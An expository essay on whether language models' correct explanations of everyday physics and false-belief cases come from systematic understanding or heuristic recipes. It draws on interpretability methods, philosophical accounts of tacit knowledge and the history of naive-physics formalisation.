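# Whether language models' correct explanations reflect systematic understanding or heuristic recipes

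## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions. Current models normally give the right answer and a sound reason when asked why a drinking glass breaks on a tile floor but survives on a carpet, or where a woman will look for keys that someone moved while she was out. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what such answers show. The answers may come from a connected understanding of objects and minds, or from many separate rules that each work for one kind of case. Researchers also dispute whether the explanations models give are evidence for either view.

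### The glass and the keys

A falling glass loses the same momentum (mass times velocity) when it stops on tile as on carpet, but it takes longer to stop on carpet. Average force multiplied by stopping time equals the change in momentum, F × Δt = m × v, so a shorter stop means a larger force. In the University of Colorado's physics demonstration *Impulse on Clay*, a clay ball that lands on a hard floor ends up wider and flatter than an identical ball that lands on foam.

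In an OpenStax textbook problem, worked through on the site College Physics Answers, a 1.2 kg glass figure breaks if the floor pushes on it with an average force of 330 newtons, and tile stops it in 0.015 seconds. About 12 of those newtons support the figure's weight. The other 318 slow it down, which corresponds to an impact at about 4 meters per second and a fall of 0.81 meters. If a carpet doubles the stopping time to 0.03 seconds, the same fall produces only about 171 newtons, and the figure survives. The material also matters. Paper folds under a force, whereas glass, according to the University of Illinois' *Glass vs. Paper* (2007), hardly bends until the force is large enough to shatter it.

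Nora puts the keys in the hall drawer and goes for a walk. While she is out, her brother moves them to the kitchen. When she comes back and wants to drive somewhere, she looks in the hall drawer because she still believes the keys are there. This explanation depends on what she wants, what she saw and what she therefore believes, not on where the keys really are.

Psychologists call a question of this form a false-belief task. It asks what someone will think or do when she is mistaken about the facts. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a doll named Anne moves it to a box. Of the 27 typically developing children asked where Sally would look, 23 chose the basket. Children under four mostly choose the box, where they know the marble is. Choosing the basket requires children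 to set aside their own knowledge, so psychologists took it as a sign that they understand that other people have beliefs of their own. The meaning of the same answer is less clear when it comes from a language model, because the model's training text may well have included this story.

Few people dispute that models give the right answers. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, passed a false-belief task. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 46 models and 142 people on 433 short everyday problems about objects and places, some with a twist. People got 71% right, while GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%.

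### What could lie behind a right answer

The simplest possibility is that the model has memorized the explanation. For example, its training text may contain someone's answer to why a glass breaks on a hard floor, and the model reproduces that answer with some of the words changed.

Or the model may have learned a rule tied to such cases, such as "glass breaks when it falls on a hard floor" or "people look for a thing where they left it". Such a rule goes well beyond memory, since it covers marble and concrete as well as tile, and spectacles on a shelf as well as keys in a drawer. But it contains nothing about forces or beliefs, so it gives the wrong answer when these don't lead to the usual outcome. A glass that falls one centimeter onto tile will probably not break. If Nora's brother texts her that he has moved the keys, she will go straight to the kitchen.

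The remaining possibility is a connected model of objects or of minds. A system with such a model would have a few pieces of knowledge (how quickly a surface stops things, how much force a material can take) and would combine them to handle the glass on tile, the one-centimeter drop, the foam in a bicycle helmet and why people bend their knees when they land. It would handle Nora in the same way, inferring what she believes from what she has seen or heard, and predicting what she will do from what she believes and wants.

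*Systematic understanding* means answering many related questions by combining a few shared pieces of knowledge, so that the answers tend to be right or wrong together. If a system has the relation between stopping time and force backwards, it should be wrong about helmets and knees as well as glasses. A *recipe*, or heuristic, is a learned rule for a particular kind of case that gives the right answer there without drawing on the reason it is right. Correcting a faulty recipe for glasses can leave every answer about helmets unchanged. It is harder to say how connected a body of knowledge must be to count as a theory.

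Both terms apply to two areas of common sense, which is what adults know about everyday objects and people without special training. *Naive physics* is the everyday grasp of how objects, liquids and forces behave. A physicist would reject parts of it, such as most people's belief that a vacuum sucks things in, but it works well enough for everyday tasks like carrying soup. *Folk psychology* is the everyday explanation and prediction of what people do from what they believe, want and feel. The physics of the glass and the psychology of the keys have little in common, and a model might have systematic understanding of one and only recipes for the other.

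A recipe can be crude or elaborate. The crudest kind is bare word association, in which "glass" brings up "breaks" because the two words often occur together, and few people now think a large model does only this. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a commentary on whether such models learn language, grants that earlier ones often relied on heuristics that could lead them astray, but denies that today's rely purely on shallow ones. That claim is about language and may not hold for reasoning about floors and keys. But it does mean that "recipe" has to cover some fairly elaborate rules for the question to be worth asking about models of 2026.

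### Where the answers and the explanations come from

Most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its Olmo 3 models and every stage of their training, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The network receives text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to make that token more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion weights, and its pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of them and academic documents nearly 14%. The rest was mostly computer code and mathematics.

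This procedure rewards the network for predicting well, however it does so, without specifying what a floor or a belief is. The network could better predict the end of "she went to look in the" by keeping track of what Nora has seen, or by using a rule that people look where they left things. Both sides can therefore appeal to training. One side can argue that a good enough predictor has to model the world the text describes, and the other that rules of thumb need less computation and work nearly as well.

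A shorter stage follows, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. In post-training, which comes next, the model first learns to imitate sample answers, then to favor better answers over worse ones. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. One version, Olmo 3 Think, learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a *reasoning model*. All of these stages also score what the model writes.

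Human-written text also includes explanations. Shaalaa's *Why does a glass vessel break when it falls*, a page on a study site, poses the same question about the hard floor and the carpet and bases its answer on the time the vessel takes to come to rest. Socratic's *Why is glass more likely to break if you drop it* uses force equals mass times acceleration to compare cement and carpet. TopperLearning's *ICSE Class 10 Answered* cites the "give" of the carpet and explains that the part of the glass touching concrete stops at once while the rest is still moving, which produces a force greater than the material can bear. Nobody has shown that a particular model trained on these three pages, but a crawl of the web collects millions like them. False-belief stories with the correct answer printed underneath are just as easy to find.

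The way the text is selected may add to this. Ettinger and colleagues trained a filter to pick out good web pages, using examples that came partly from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations fit for a five-year-old. Pages that scored well could then appear in the training mix more than once. It is therefore unsurprising that a model can explain the glass, since it has been trained to produce many paragraphs of that kind.

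### Answer, explanation and process

Three things are easy to confuse here. The *answer* is what the model concludes, such as that the glass breaks or that Nora looks in the hall drawer. The *explanation* is the text the model offers in support, about stopping times or beliefs. The *process* is whatever happened inside the network that made it give this answer.

A model can explain an outcome correctly without describing how it reached its own answer. The carpet does lengthen the stopping time, and a model may say so even if it picked "breaks" using a rule about glass and tile that doesn't involve stopping times. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the answer. A correct explanation is not necessarily faithful, and neither are the steps a reasoning model writes before its answer, so researchers have to test whether the answer depended on them.

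People show the same gap. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier experiments in which adults who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones were slow to judge that 798 is even, and often called it odd. Some who got it right still held that 798 is "less even" than 400. If they were applying the rule they stated, the 7 and the 9 should have made no difference.

### Looking at the process

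Researchers can inspect and change the process inside a language model in ways they can't with a person. For each input token, the network computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are its *internal activity*, which differs for every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the layers as turning the input step by step into more abstract representations, built from patterns that the network found during training and that nobody programmed in.

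Most current models also contain *attention heads*, small components that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. When the model is completing "The glass fell on the tile. The glass", for example, a head may bring forward information from "tile". Each layer has many heads with different functions.

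An *intervention* changes or removes part of this activity to see what the answer depends on. Before the network produces a word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Let D be the logit of "breaks" minus the logit of "survives". In an intervention called patching, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about tile and notes D, then runs it on the same sentence with "carpet" and records the activity of a single head. She then repeats the tile run, replacing only that head's activity with the activity recorded from the carpet run. If D drops sharply, the head was carrying information about the floor that the answer depended on. If D barely changes, the answer did not depend on that head to distinguish tile from carpet. Ablation is a blunter method that sets the head's activity to zero.

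Patching can help test whether a model uses recipes because the researcher chooses what to change. Studdiford and Lupyan start from sentences such as "The painting is North of Ali". Changing "North" to "South" should alter the answer to a question about directions, but changing "painting" to "mountain" should not. If patching a head has an effect mostly when the painting is changed to a mountain, the head is responding to the particular content and not to the relation the question is about.

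Zeroing a head can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage. To control for this, Studdiford and Lupyan also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. These methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers could not use them on GPT-5.2.

### What turns on the question

A right answer that comes from systematic understanding is some reason to trust the system in the next case, even one that nobody has thought to test, whereas one that comes from a recipe supports trust only in cases of the same kind, and the user may not know which cases those are.

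One category of *BrainBench* (2026) tests models on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is sensible for most nearby places, but a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Models averaged 40% in this category, though they have no trouble stating that requirement. *BrainBench* attributes the failures to surface heuristics that the models do not override. It infers this from which questions the models missed, without examining their internal workings. Newer models may well do better on these particular puzzles.

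The concern extends beyond the car wash example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because they do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

What to look for in a model depends on what common sense is in people, and there are three views of that. The first is that common sense is a theory, largely a *tacit* one, which shapes what people say and do even though they may be unable to state it. The second is that it is a body of practices, skilled ways of dealing with things and people, with no underlying theory. The third, which Studdiford and Lupyan defend, is that people also reason largely by recipe, matching the case in front of them to patterns they already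 know.

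## What separates a theory from a set of recipes

All three views assume that having a theory is different from having many recipes. Correct answers often don't show which one a system has, because a recipe can be right in every case anyone has tried. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recounts an example from image recognition that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. A network labeled pictures of horses correctly by relying on a watermark that appeared in all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so a high score was no evidence that the network could recognize a horse.

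### Ten objects and ten surfaces

A simplified version of the dropped-glass example makes counting possible. Suppose ten objects range in fragility from 1 (a thick beer mug) to 10 (a Christmas bauble), and ten surfaces range in hardness from 1 (a deep carpet) to 10 (a stone floor). An object breaks when its fragility plus the surface's hardness exceeds 10. The mug breaks only on stone, while the bauble breaks even on the carpet.

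Someone with a theory of these drops needs only 20 ratings and one rule to get all 100 right. Under a much cruder recipe, which leaves out the surface, an object breaks if its fragility is 6 or more. This is right in 75 cases. It fails on ten drops in which a fragile object survives a soft landing and 15 in which a sturdier one breaks on a hard surface. Adding two exceptions raises the number of correct answers to 87: everything breaks on surfaces of hardness 9 or 10, and nothing breaks on surfaces of hardness 1 or 2. The exceptions fix 16 mistakes but add four new ones, including the bauble on the carpet.

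The theory and both recipes agree about 71 of the drops, so questions about those drops can't distinguish them. Everyday questions also tend to be easy ones, since a wine glass on tile comes up far more often than a fairly sturdy bowl on linoleum. Both recipes are right about all 55 drops in which an object of fragility 6 or more lands on a surface of hardness 5 or more, or a sturdier object lands on a surface of hardness 5 or less. Even a test of five random drops would expose no mistake in the patched recipe about half the time. The most useful cases are the nine in which both recipes are wrong. Most of these are close calls, such as an object of fragility 6 that just survives on a surface of hardness 4, or one of fragility 5 that just breaks on a surface of hardness 6.

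Asking for a reason doesn't help much in telling a theory from a recipe, as with the glass and the carpet. The theory and both recipes can all come with the same true explanation, that the object was too fragile for such a hard surface.

### Learned together, lost together, revised together

The philosopher Gareth Evans worked out a way to distinguish theories that give the same answers in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). His example is a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, to say for example that John is bald, so there are 100 sentences. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) compares two theories of this language. One has 100 axioms (basic statements), each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21. Ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates apply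 to, and the last states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing its name refers to.

The two theories agree about every sentence, so a speaker's correct understanding is no reason to attribute one to her rather than the other. Evans's solution was to treat each theory as a claim about what causes her understanding. If the list is right, she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the word-by-word theory is right, she has 20 states, one for each word. Understanding a sentence then involves two of these states, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences.

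Evans counted 20 states for 21 axioms because his definition of tacit knowledge already covers how names and predicates combine. In Wright's formulation, a speaker tacitly knows that a name refers to John if, for any predicate she understands, she is disposed to judge the sentence joining it to that name true just when John has the property the predicate expresses. By a disposition, Evans meant an underlying state that causes the regularity in what she does, not just the regularity itself.

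Wright reports that Evans thought that evidence about how a speaker learns and loses sentences could decide the matter. Suppose a speaker has heard "John is bald" and "Harry is happy", and then understands "John is happy" the first time she hears it. One state for each word would explain this, but a hundred separate states would not. Similarly, if she loses one sentence about John through illness or forgetting, and tends to lose the other nine with it, all ten probably depended on a single state.

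Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, added a third test, based on what a speaker revises together. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, retells the case that led him to add it, in which what a speaker loses together is misleading evidence. Davies imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a memory laid out as a ten-by-ten grid. Two types of nutrient keep the memory cells working. When a supply fails, she may lose all ten sentences about John at once, as if she had forgotten the name, even though the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells contain. If she found out that the name refers to John's brother, she would have to correct ten entries one by one, while a speaker with a single state for the name would need only one correction.

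According to the post, revision may not settle the matter, because another odd mechanism could imitate this pattern too. That is a fair warning about any single test, but success on all three is much harder to attribute to recipes than correct answers alone.

The same tests apply to the falling objects. Suppose there is an eleventh object, a vase whose true fragility is 4, but the only information given is that it broke on a surface of hardness 7.

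| Method | Contents | Right out of 100 | Prediction for the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 100 separate verdicts | 100 | None for any other surface |
| Theory | 20 ratings and one rule | 100 | Breaks on 8, 9 and 10; softer surfaces stay open |
| Fragility recipe | Ten labels, "fragile" or "sturdy" | 75 | Breaks on every surface, which is wrong for 1 to 6 |
| Patched recipe | Ten labels and two exceptions | 87 | Breaks on 3 to 10, which is wrong for 3 to 6 |

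If the vase then survives a drop onto a surface of hardness 6, the theory implies that its fragility is 4, which determines the outcome on all ten surfaces. Neither recipe can fit both drops, because the label "fragile" wrongly predicts that the vase breaks on the second drop and "sturdy" wrongly predicts that it survives the first.

Two methods that agree on all 100 drops can still differ in how easily they are revised. Instead of the theory's one rule, someone might learn a cutoff for each surface, such as "on hardness 8, things break from fragility 3 upward". Ten correct cutoffs would never give a wrong answer. But if someone lowers the shelf the objects fall from, so that they break only when the total exceeds 12, a person using the theory changes one number, and 19 verdicts change from "breaks" to "survives". A person using separate cutoffs must change all ten, and if they correct only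 the cutoff for tile, they will still be wrong about marble. The blog post also describes a counterpart in Evans's language, a theory that builds the rule of combination into each of the ten predicates instead of stating it once.

These tests check for a common cause. Budding quotes a requirement that Davies called *causal systematicity*. A system is causally systematic relative to a pattern in its answers if a single component helps to produce all the answers that share the pattern, such as all the sentences about John or all the drops of the vase.

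A similar idea is central to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist with a phrasebook could learn one without the other. They called this connection between abilities *systematicity*, and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts and that these two thoughts share the same ones. They didn't deny that a neural network could learn both sentences, but they argued that nothing in its design required it to, so the design could not explain why the abilities always go together in people.

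That argument leaves open what a particular network has learned. Systematicity in their sense is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it describes what someone can do, and a sufficiently complete phrasebook contains both sentences. Davies's requirement concerns what produces the answers, so it excludes the phrasebook.

### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers of science have a related account of understanding why something happened. According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), a good explanation shows what the outcome depends on, so someone who grasps it can say what would have happened if things had been different. A person who understands why Nora looked in the hall drawer should be able to say where she would have looked if she had seen her brother through the kitchen window, or if she had wanted her umbrella instead of her keys.

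A stated explanation is weak evidence in itself, but it is useful because it mentions factors that a tester can change first. Suppose an object of fragility 7 breaks on a surface of hardness 8. The theory and both recipes predict this correctly, and each can come with the explanation that the surface was too hard. The tester might then try a softer surface. On hardness 3 the object survives, since the total is exactly 10, but both recipes predict that it breaks.

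A list of all 100 verdicts would answer that question correctly, though. It would fail only on questions outside the list, about the vase or the lower shelf, and a longer list could include those too. Ned Block took this argument to its limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block attacks a version of the idea behind the test, that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever a judge might type is intelligent.

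Block imagines a large team of programmers who write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and a machine that stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would pass the test, yet in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

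Block allows that intelligence could come about differently than it does in people. He also describes Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychology works very differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Similarly, a language model could have a theory of falling objects without representing fragility in anything like the way a person does, as long as something in the model serves the same function across related cases.

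*Psychologism and Behaviorism* also addresses the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admitting the figure is arbitrary, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't defeat his argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible.

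Size matters for language models, however. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, too few to hold a list of that kind, so it must have some more compact way of answering new questions. This rules out the pure list but doesn't favor theories over recipes. The fragility recipe is more compact than the theory, since it needs ten yes-or-no labels instead of 20 ratings, and it is also the least accurate method in the table. A network with limited room might well end up with recipes. Block suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a smaller stock of conversations with a set of tricks. His example is Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind when she thought of him.

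*Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami's 2005 reply to Block, agrees with him that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. On this view the machine is like a suitor who recites lines that a friend whispers to him. He produces the right words, but he isn't answering anyone. This may be a better description of what is wrong with the machine, but a judge still can't detect the fault from a transcript. The judge needs to know where the words came from, because a recitation and a real reply can be identical.

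### Whether theories with the same output really differ

Some philosophers would say that if a list and a theory agree about every case, there is no further fact about which of them a person has. W. V. Quine raised a version of this objection in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who had proposed that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules they can't state. As Budding explains the objection, many sets of rules fit the same speech, and if the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what would make one set the one that guides her.

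"The same output" usually means the same output on the cases tried so far. The fragility recipe matches the theory until someone tests a combination of object and surface that the recipe gets wrong, and the list of 100 verdicts matches it until someone asks about the vase. Budding also relies on what happens when someone intervenes inside the system. Altering a component that several answers share should change all of them, whereas altering one entry in a list should change only that entry. An experimenter could find these differences, so Quine's worry shows that ordinary correct use can't establish the contrast, not that the contrast is empty.

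Wright's objection is harder to answer. He agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but asks why it should support the 21 axioms. Someone could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence about John. This would account for the same evidence, and the added claim is only about causes and doesn't mention what any name refers to. According to the blog post, Alexander Miller replies that if a theory succeeds only by giving the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its individual statements are about.

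Accepting Wright's objection changes little in the case of falling objects. Suppose a model contains some quantity that raises or lowers all its predictions about the vase together, whatever the surface. Whether we call this quantity the model's estimate of fragility or an unnamed common cause, we should expect the same answer about the next surface, which is what a user of the model needs to know. The objection matters more to anyone who wants to claim that the model has the concept of fragility.

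Evans himself thought that tacit knowledge of this kind falls short of belief. In Wright's retelling, his argument compares a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The person can use her belief for any number of purposes, depending on what else she thinks and wants. She can keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy or take small daily doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to avoid it. Evans held that a speaker's tacit grasp of an axiom is limited in the same way, since it serves only to produce and understand sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes from this that such a grasp isn't knowledge at all.

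Systematic understanding requires that a system's answers have a common cause, and also that the system can use the same knowledge for different purposes. A system could have an accurate fragility rating for every object but use it only to answer "will it break?" It might decide how to pack the same objects for a house move using unrelated rules about newspaper and boxes. Its answers about drops would have the common cause that Davies requires, but few people would say that it understood fragility.

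Waights Hickman notes in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence* that a person with implicit knowledge of grammar typically can't put it into words, and may not even have the concepts to do so. A person's inability to state a rule is therefore no evidence that they lack the knowledge. A language model, by contrast, can usually state the rule, but it is unclear whether anything corresponding to that rule produces the model's other answers.

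### Whether a neural network could meet the requirement

Another objection is that this contrast should not be applied to neural networks. Evans's account assigns a separate state to each word, and a network has no obvious counterpart to these states because its knowledge lies in weights, nearly all of which contribute to many different answers. Davies himself concluded in 1990 that the networks of his day could not have tacit knowledge, for a reason that Budding examines in detail.

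Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for a system that takes in and produces sentences. Related answers must share a cause, a requirement called causal systematicity. Inputs with the same meaning must also share a physical property, so that the system processes them all through the same component. Davies thought that neural networks failed this last condition. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have nothing strictly in common, there is no guarantee that the same component will process both.

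Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers. She argues that two sentences about the Eiffel Tower need only produce similar patterns, not identical ones, because the network can then process them in similar ways. She accepts that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same.

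Budding's main evidence comes from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activity until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought back the right answer. The parts that mattered most were in the middle layers. The researchers then edited the weights there to replace one fact with another. In Budding's example, the edit moves the tower to Berlin, and the model then describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. The new fact usually appeared in reworded sentences too, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if a single component were responsible for all the model's statements about where the tower is.

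Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, for several reasons. Some edits didn't carry over to other wordings, and some changed facts they weren't meant to change. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other locations worked about as well as edits at the locations the tracing method had identified, so the method may not reliably show where a fact is stored. The same units in a network often contribute to several unrelated computations, and several layers may do the same job. GPT-J is also far weaker than the models of 2026. Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models have tacit knowledge too, but Meng and colleagues didn't test this.

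Most of the evidence concerns different ways of stating a single fact. A system with a list of 100 verdicts could pass that test if it recognized each question however someone worded it, since changing the verdict for "vase on tile" would also change the answer to "what if I drop the vase on a tiled floor?" Each of Evans's 20 states does more than this, because it combines with ten others to give ten different meanings. The Brandenburg Gate example is also more impressive, because the model has to combine the tower's new location with something else it has learned about Berlin. If edits regularly had consequences like that, they would be much better evidence of a theory than any number of paraphrases.

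The other doubt is that recipes also work by similarity, so a network that processes inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, as it may well do, could still be using a recipe. A person who has never dropped a particular jar may predict whatever happened to the most similar jar she has seen. In the ten-by-ten example, objects of fragility 5 and 6 differ very little, but the fragility recipe treats them as opposites, while the theory treats them differently on only one surface. Budding's weaker condition explains how a network could give related inputs a common cause, but it doesn't show that this cause follows the relations that matter, such as how hard a surface is, rather than a looser resemblance between topics.

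The objection from neural networks doesn't rule out theories in language models. A component could be a pattern spread over thousands of weights in several layers rather than a separate part, provided that changing it changes the related answers together without changing the others.

### Degrees and domains

Both of those conditions are matters of degree. Budding observes that a perfectly systematic network would carry every edit over to all the related questions and no others, and GPT-J came only fairly close to this. A set of recipes can also approach a theory gradually. Adding two exceptions to the fragility recipe gives the patched recipe, and adding more would remove more of its mistakes. With a correct cutoff for every surface, it would make none. The ten cutoffs and ten fragility ratings would then look a good deal like a theory, but they would still not respond like one if someone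 lowered the shelf. Because there is no sharp point at which recipes become understanding, it is more informative to ask how many related answers a single correction fixes and how far those answers are from the original case.

The answer also depends on the subject. Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so the same system can have it for one group of answers and lack it for another. Ordinary speakers, for example, work out most English sentences from the words but have to learn "spill the beans" as a unit. Likewise, a model might use a single component for everything it writes about the location of the Eiffel Tower, but a collection of cutoffs and exceptions for what happens to crockery dropped on different floors. Even within naive physics, evidence that a model has a theory of falling objects would leave open whether it has one of spilled liquids.

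## The view that common sense is a theory

In *The Naive Physics Perplex*, the computer scientist Davis (1998) describes a gardener who protects a plant with a long, delicate stem from the wind by pushing a stake into the ground beside it and tying the stem to the stake with string. Davis then poses about twenty questions about variants of this example, such as what happens if the stake only stands on the ground, if the plant is growing out of rock, or if the gardener uses a rubber band or a cobweb instead of string. Most adults can answer nearly all of them, although few have seen a plant tied up with a cobweb. Davis thinks that answering such questions shows understanding better than giving an explanation does, because a programmer can store one explanation in advance but can't foresee every variant.

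The questions mention six things to tie with, three kinds of ground, four ways to fasten the ends and four kinds of stake, including those in the original arrangement. These combine into 288 situations. Someone who knows how each of the 17 items behaves, and how a tie, a stake and the ground hold something up together, can work out all 288. People cope with far more situations than they could have learned about one at a time, and this is the main reason for thinking that common sense is a theory.

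### Writing down naive physics

Patrick Hayes, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed that his colleagues write this theory down. His "Naive Physics Manifesto", circulated in 1978 and published in 1979, called for a formal statement of what people know about the whole range of everyday physical phenomena. He preferred to write it in first-order logic, a language for stating facts about objects and their relations and drawing conclusions from them by fixed rules.

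Hayes also wanted the statement to be dense, with many facts for each concept. Davis explains that Hayes thought only a rich set of links between concepts could fix what the symbols meant. If a program's only fact about liquids is that they run downhill, its symbol for "liquid" could also stand for marbles. Adding that liquids take the shape of their container, soak into cloth and leave surfaces wet rules out marbles.

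Hayes called a group of concepts a cluster if they had many more links to each other than to other concepts. He listed ten clusters, including "support", "inside and outside", "forces and movements" and "liquids". He proposed that each member of a committee formalize one cluster, and that the committee meet to fit the results together. He wanted no one to write a program that used the theory until it was largely complete, because people trying to get a program to work are tempted to simplify the knowledge in it. Hayes expected researchers to recognize a real cluster when facts occurred to them faster than they could write them down, but Davis, who has spent years on this kind of work, says this has never happened to him.

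Hayes drafted the liquids cluster in "Ontology for Liquids". *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) describes how it classifies liquids. A liquid may be in bulk, like coffee in a cup, or divided, like mist. It may be still, moving gently or moving energetically. It may be supported or unsupported, and it may fill a space or cling to a surface. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, of which Hayes thought 15 were physically possible. The other nine would include a pool of coffee hanging motionless in midair.

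The cluster also needs a way to keep track of liquids. A cup remains one object when someone moves it, but the coffee in a pot can end up in three cups and a puddle. Hayes therefore treated a region of space that changes over time, such as the space the coffee fills, as an entity, which he called a history.

People can use knowledge like this to reason in several directions. Davis points out that someone who knows that liquid leaks through a hole in the bottom of a cup but not through a dent can predict a leak from a hole, infer a hole from a leak, or put holes in a bowl to make a colander. According to Evans, the rat that avoids a food lacks this flexibility.

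Hayes's draft had serious gaps. He assumed that nearly every history occupies a fixed region for a certain time. This is true of a full bathtub but not of an overflowing one, which was one of his two main examples. His theory also requires liquid that passes the edge of a container to fall straight down, so it can never spill outward. Davis's theory of pouring, published about thirty years later, fixes some of these problems but leaves out splashes, pressure and floating objects, and makes wrong predictions about liquid flowing down a channel.

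Drew McDermott, who had worked in the same logical tradition, gave up on it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Hayes assumed that researchers could write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. McDermott replied that this works only if most everyday reasoning is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. He thought that very little everyday reasoning is deductive. For example, a person who sees a puddle under a cup may conclude that the cup is cracked, but this doesn't follow, since someone may have spilled the coffee.

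Logicians had tried to handle such cases with default rules like "things stay as they are unless something changes them". Steve Hanks and McDermott showed how these could go wrong with an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The obvious conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the man dies. But the default rule equally allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, because then the man stays alive.

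Davis answers part of this criticism by noting that Hayes never claimed that a reasoner must prove theorems. The definition of a programming language determines what a compiler, which translates code for the machine, should produce, but the compiler need not contain anything that looks like the definition. Similarly, a theory of liquids could describe which conclusions are right without appearing in the mind or program that reaches them.

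This doesn't deal with the puddle example, though. If the best conclusion doesn't follow from the theory, the theory can't be what makes it the best conclusion. McDermott's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that logic is the right form for common sense, but a weaker reason to doubt that people have a theory, since they may know a great deal that nobody has managed to write down. Still, the view would be easier to believe if someone had produced a compact theory that covered even what happens in a kitchen.

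### Beliefs and desires as hidden causes

Philosophers made a similar proposal about folk psychology. Adam Morton named it the *theory-theory* in 1980, and developmental psychologists later took it up. David Lewis suggested in 1972 that we imagine collecting everything that everyone knows about the causes and effects of mental states. For example, people tend to believe what they see, and someone who wants something and believes an action will get it tends to take that action. A belief is then whatever state plays the part that these statements assign to beliefs. Like Hayes's symbols, the word "belief" gets its meaning from its links to many other words.

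On this view, people explain Nora's trip to the hall drawer much as a physicist explains a track in a detector. They can't see her belief, so they infer it from what she saw, then use it together with her desire for the keys to predict where she will look. Paul Churchland emphasized in 1981 that the generalizations behind such explanations work like scientific laws. He also concluded that folk psychology could be false, and probably is, because it has hardly improved since ancient Greece and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. Most defenders of the view reject that conclusion, but even if he was right, a false theory can be just as systematic as a true one.

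In 1992, Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that children develop the theory by revising it in response to evidence, as scientists do. Two-year-olds explain actions mainly by what people want. Three-year-olds begin to mention beliefs, but usually can't predict that someone will act on a false one. Most children can by about five.

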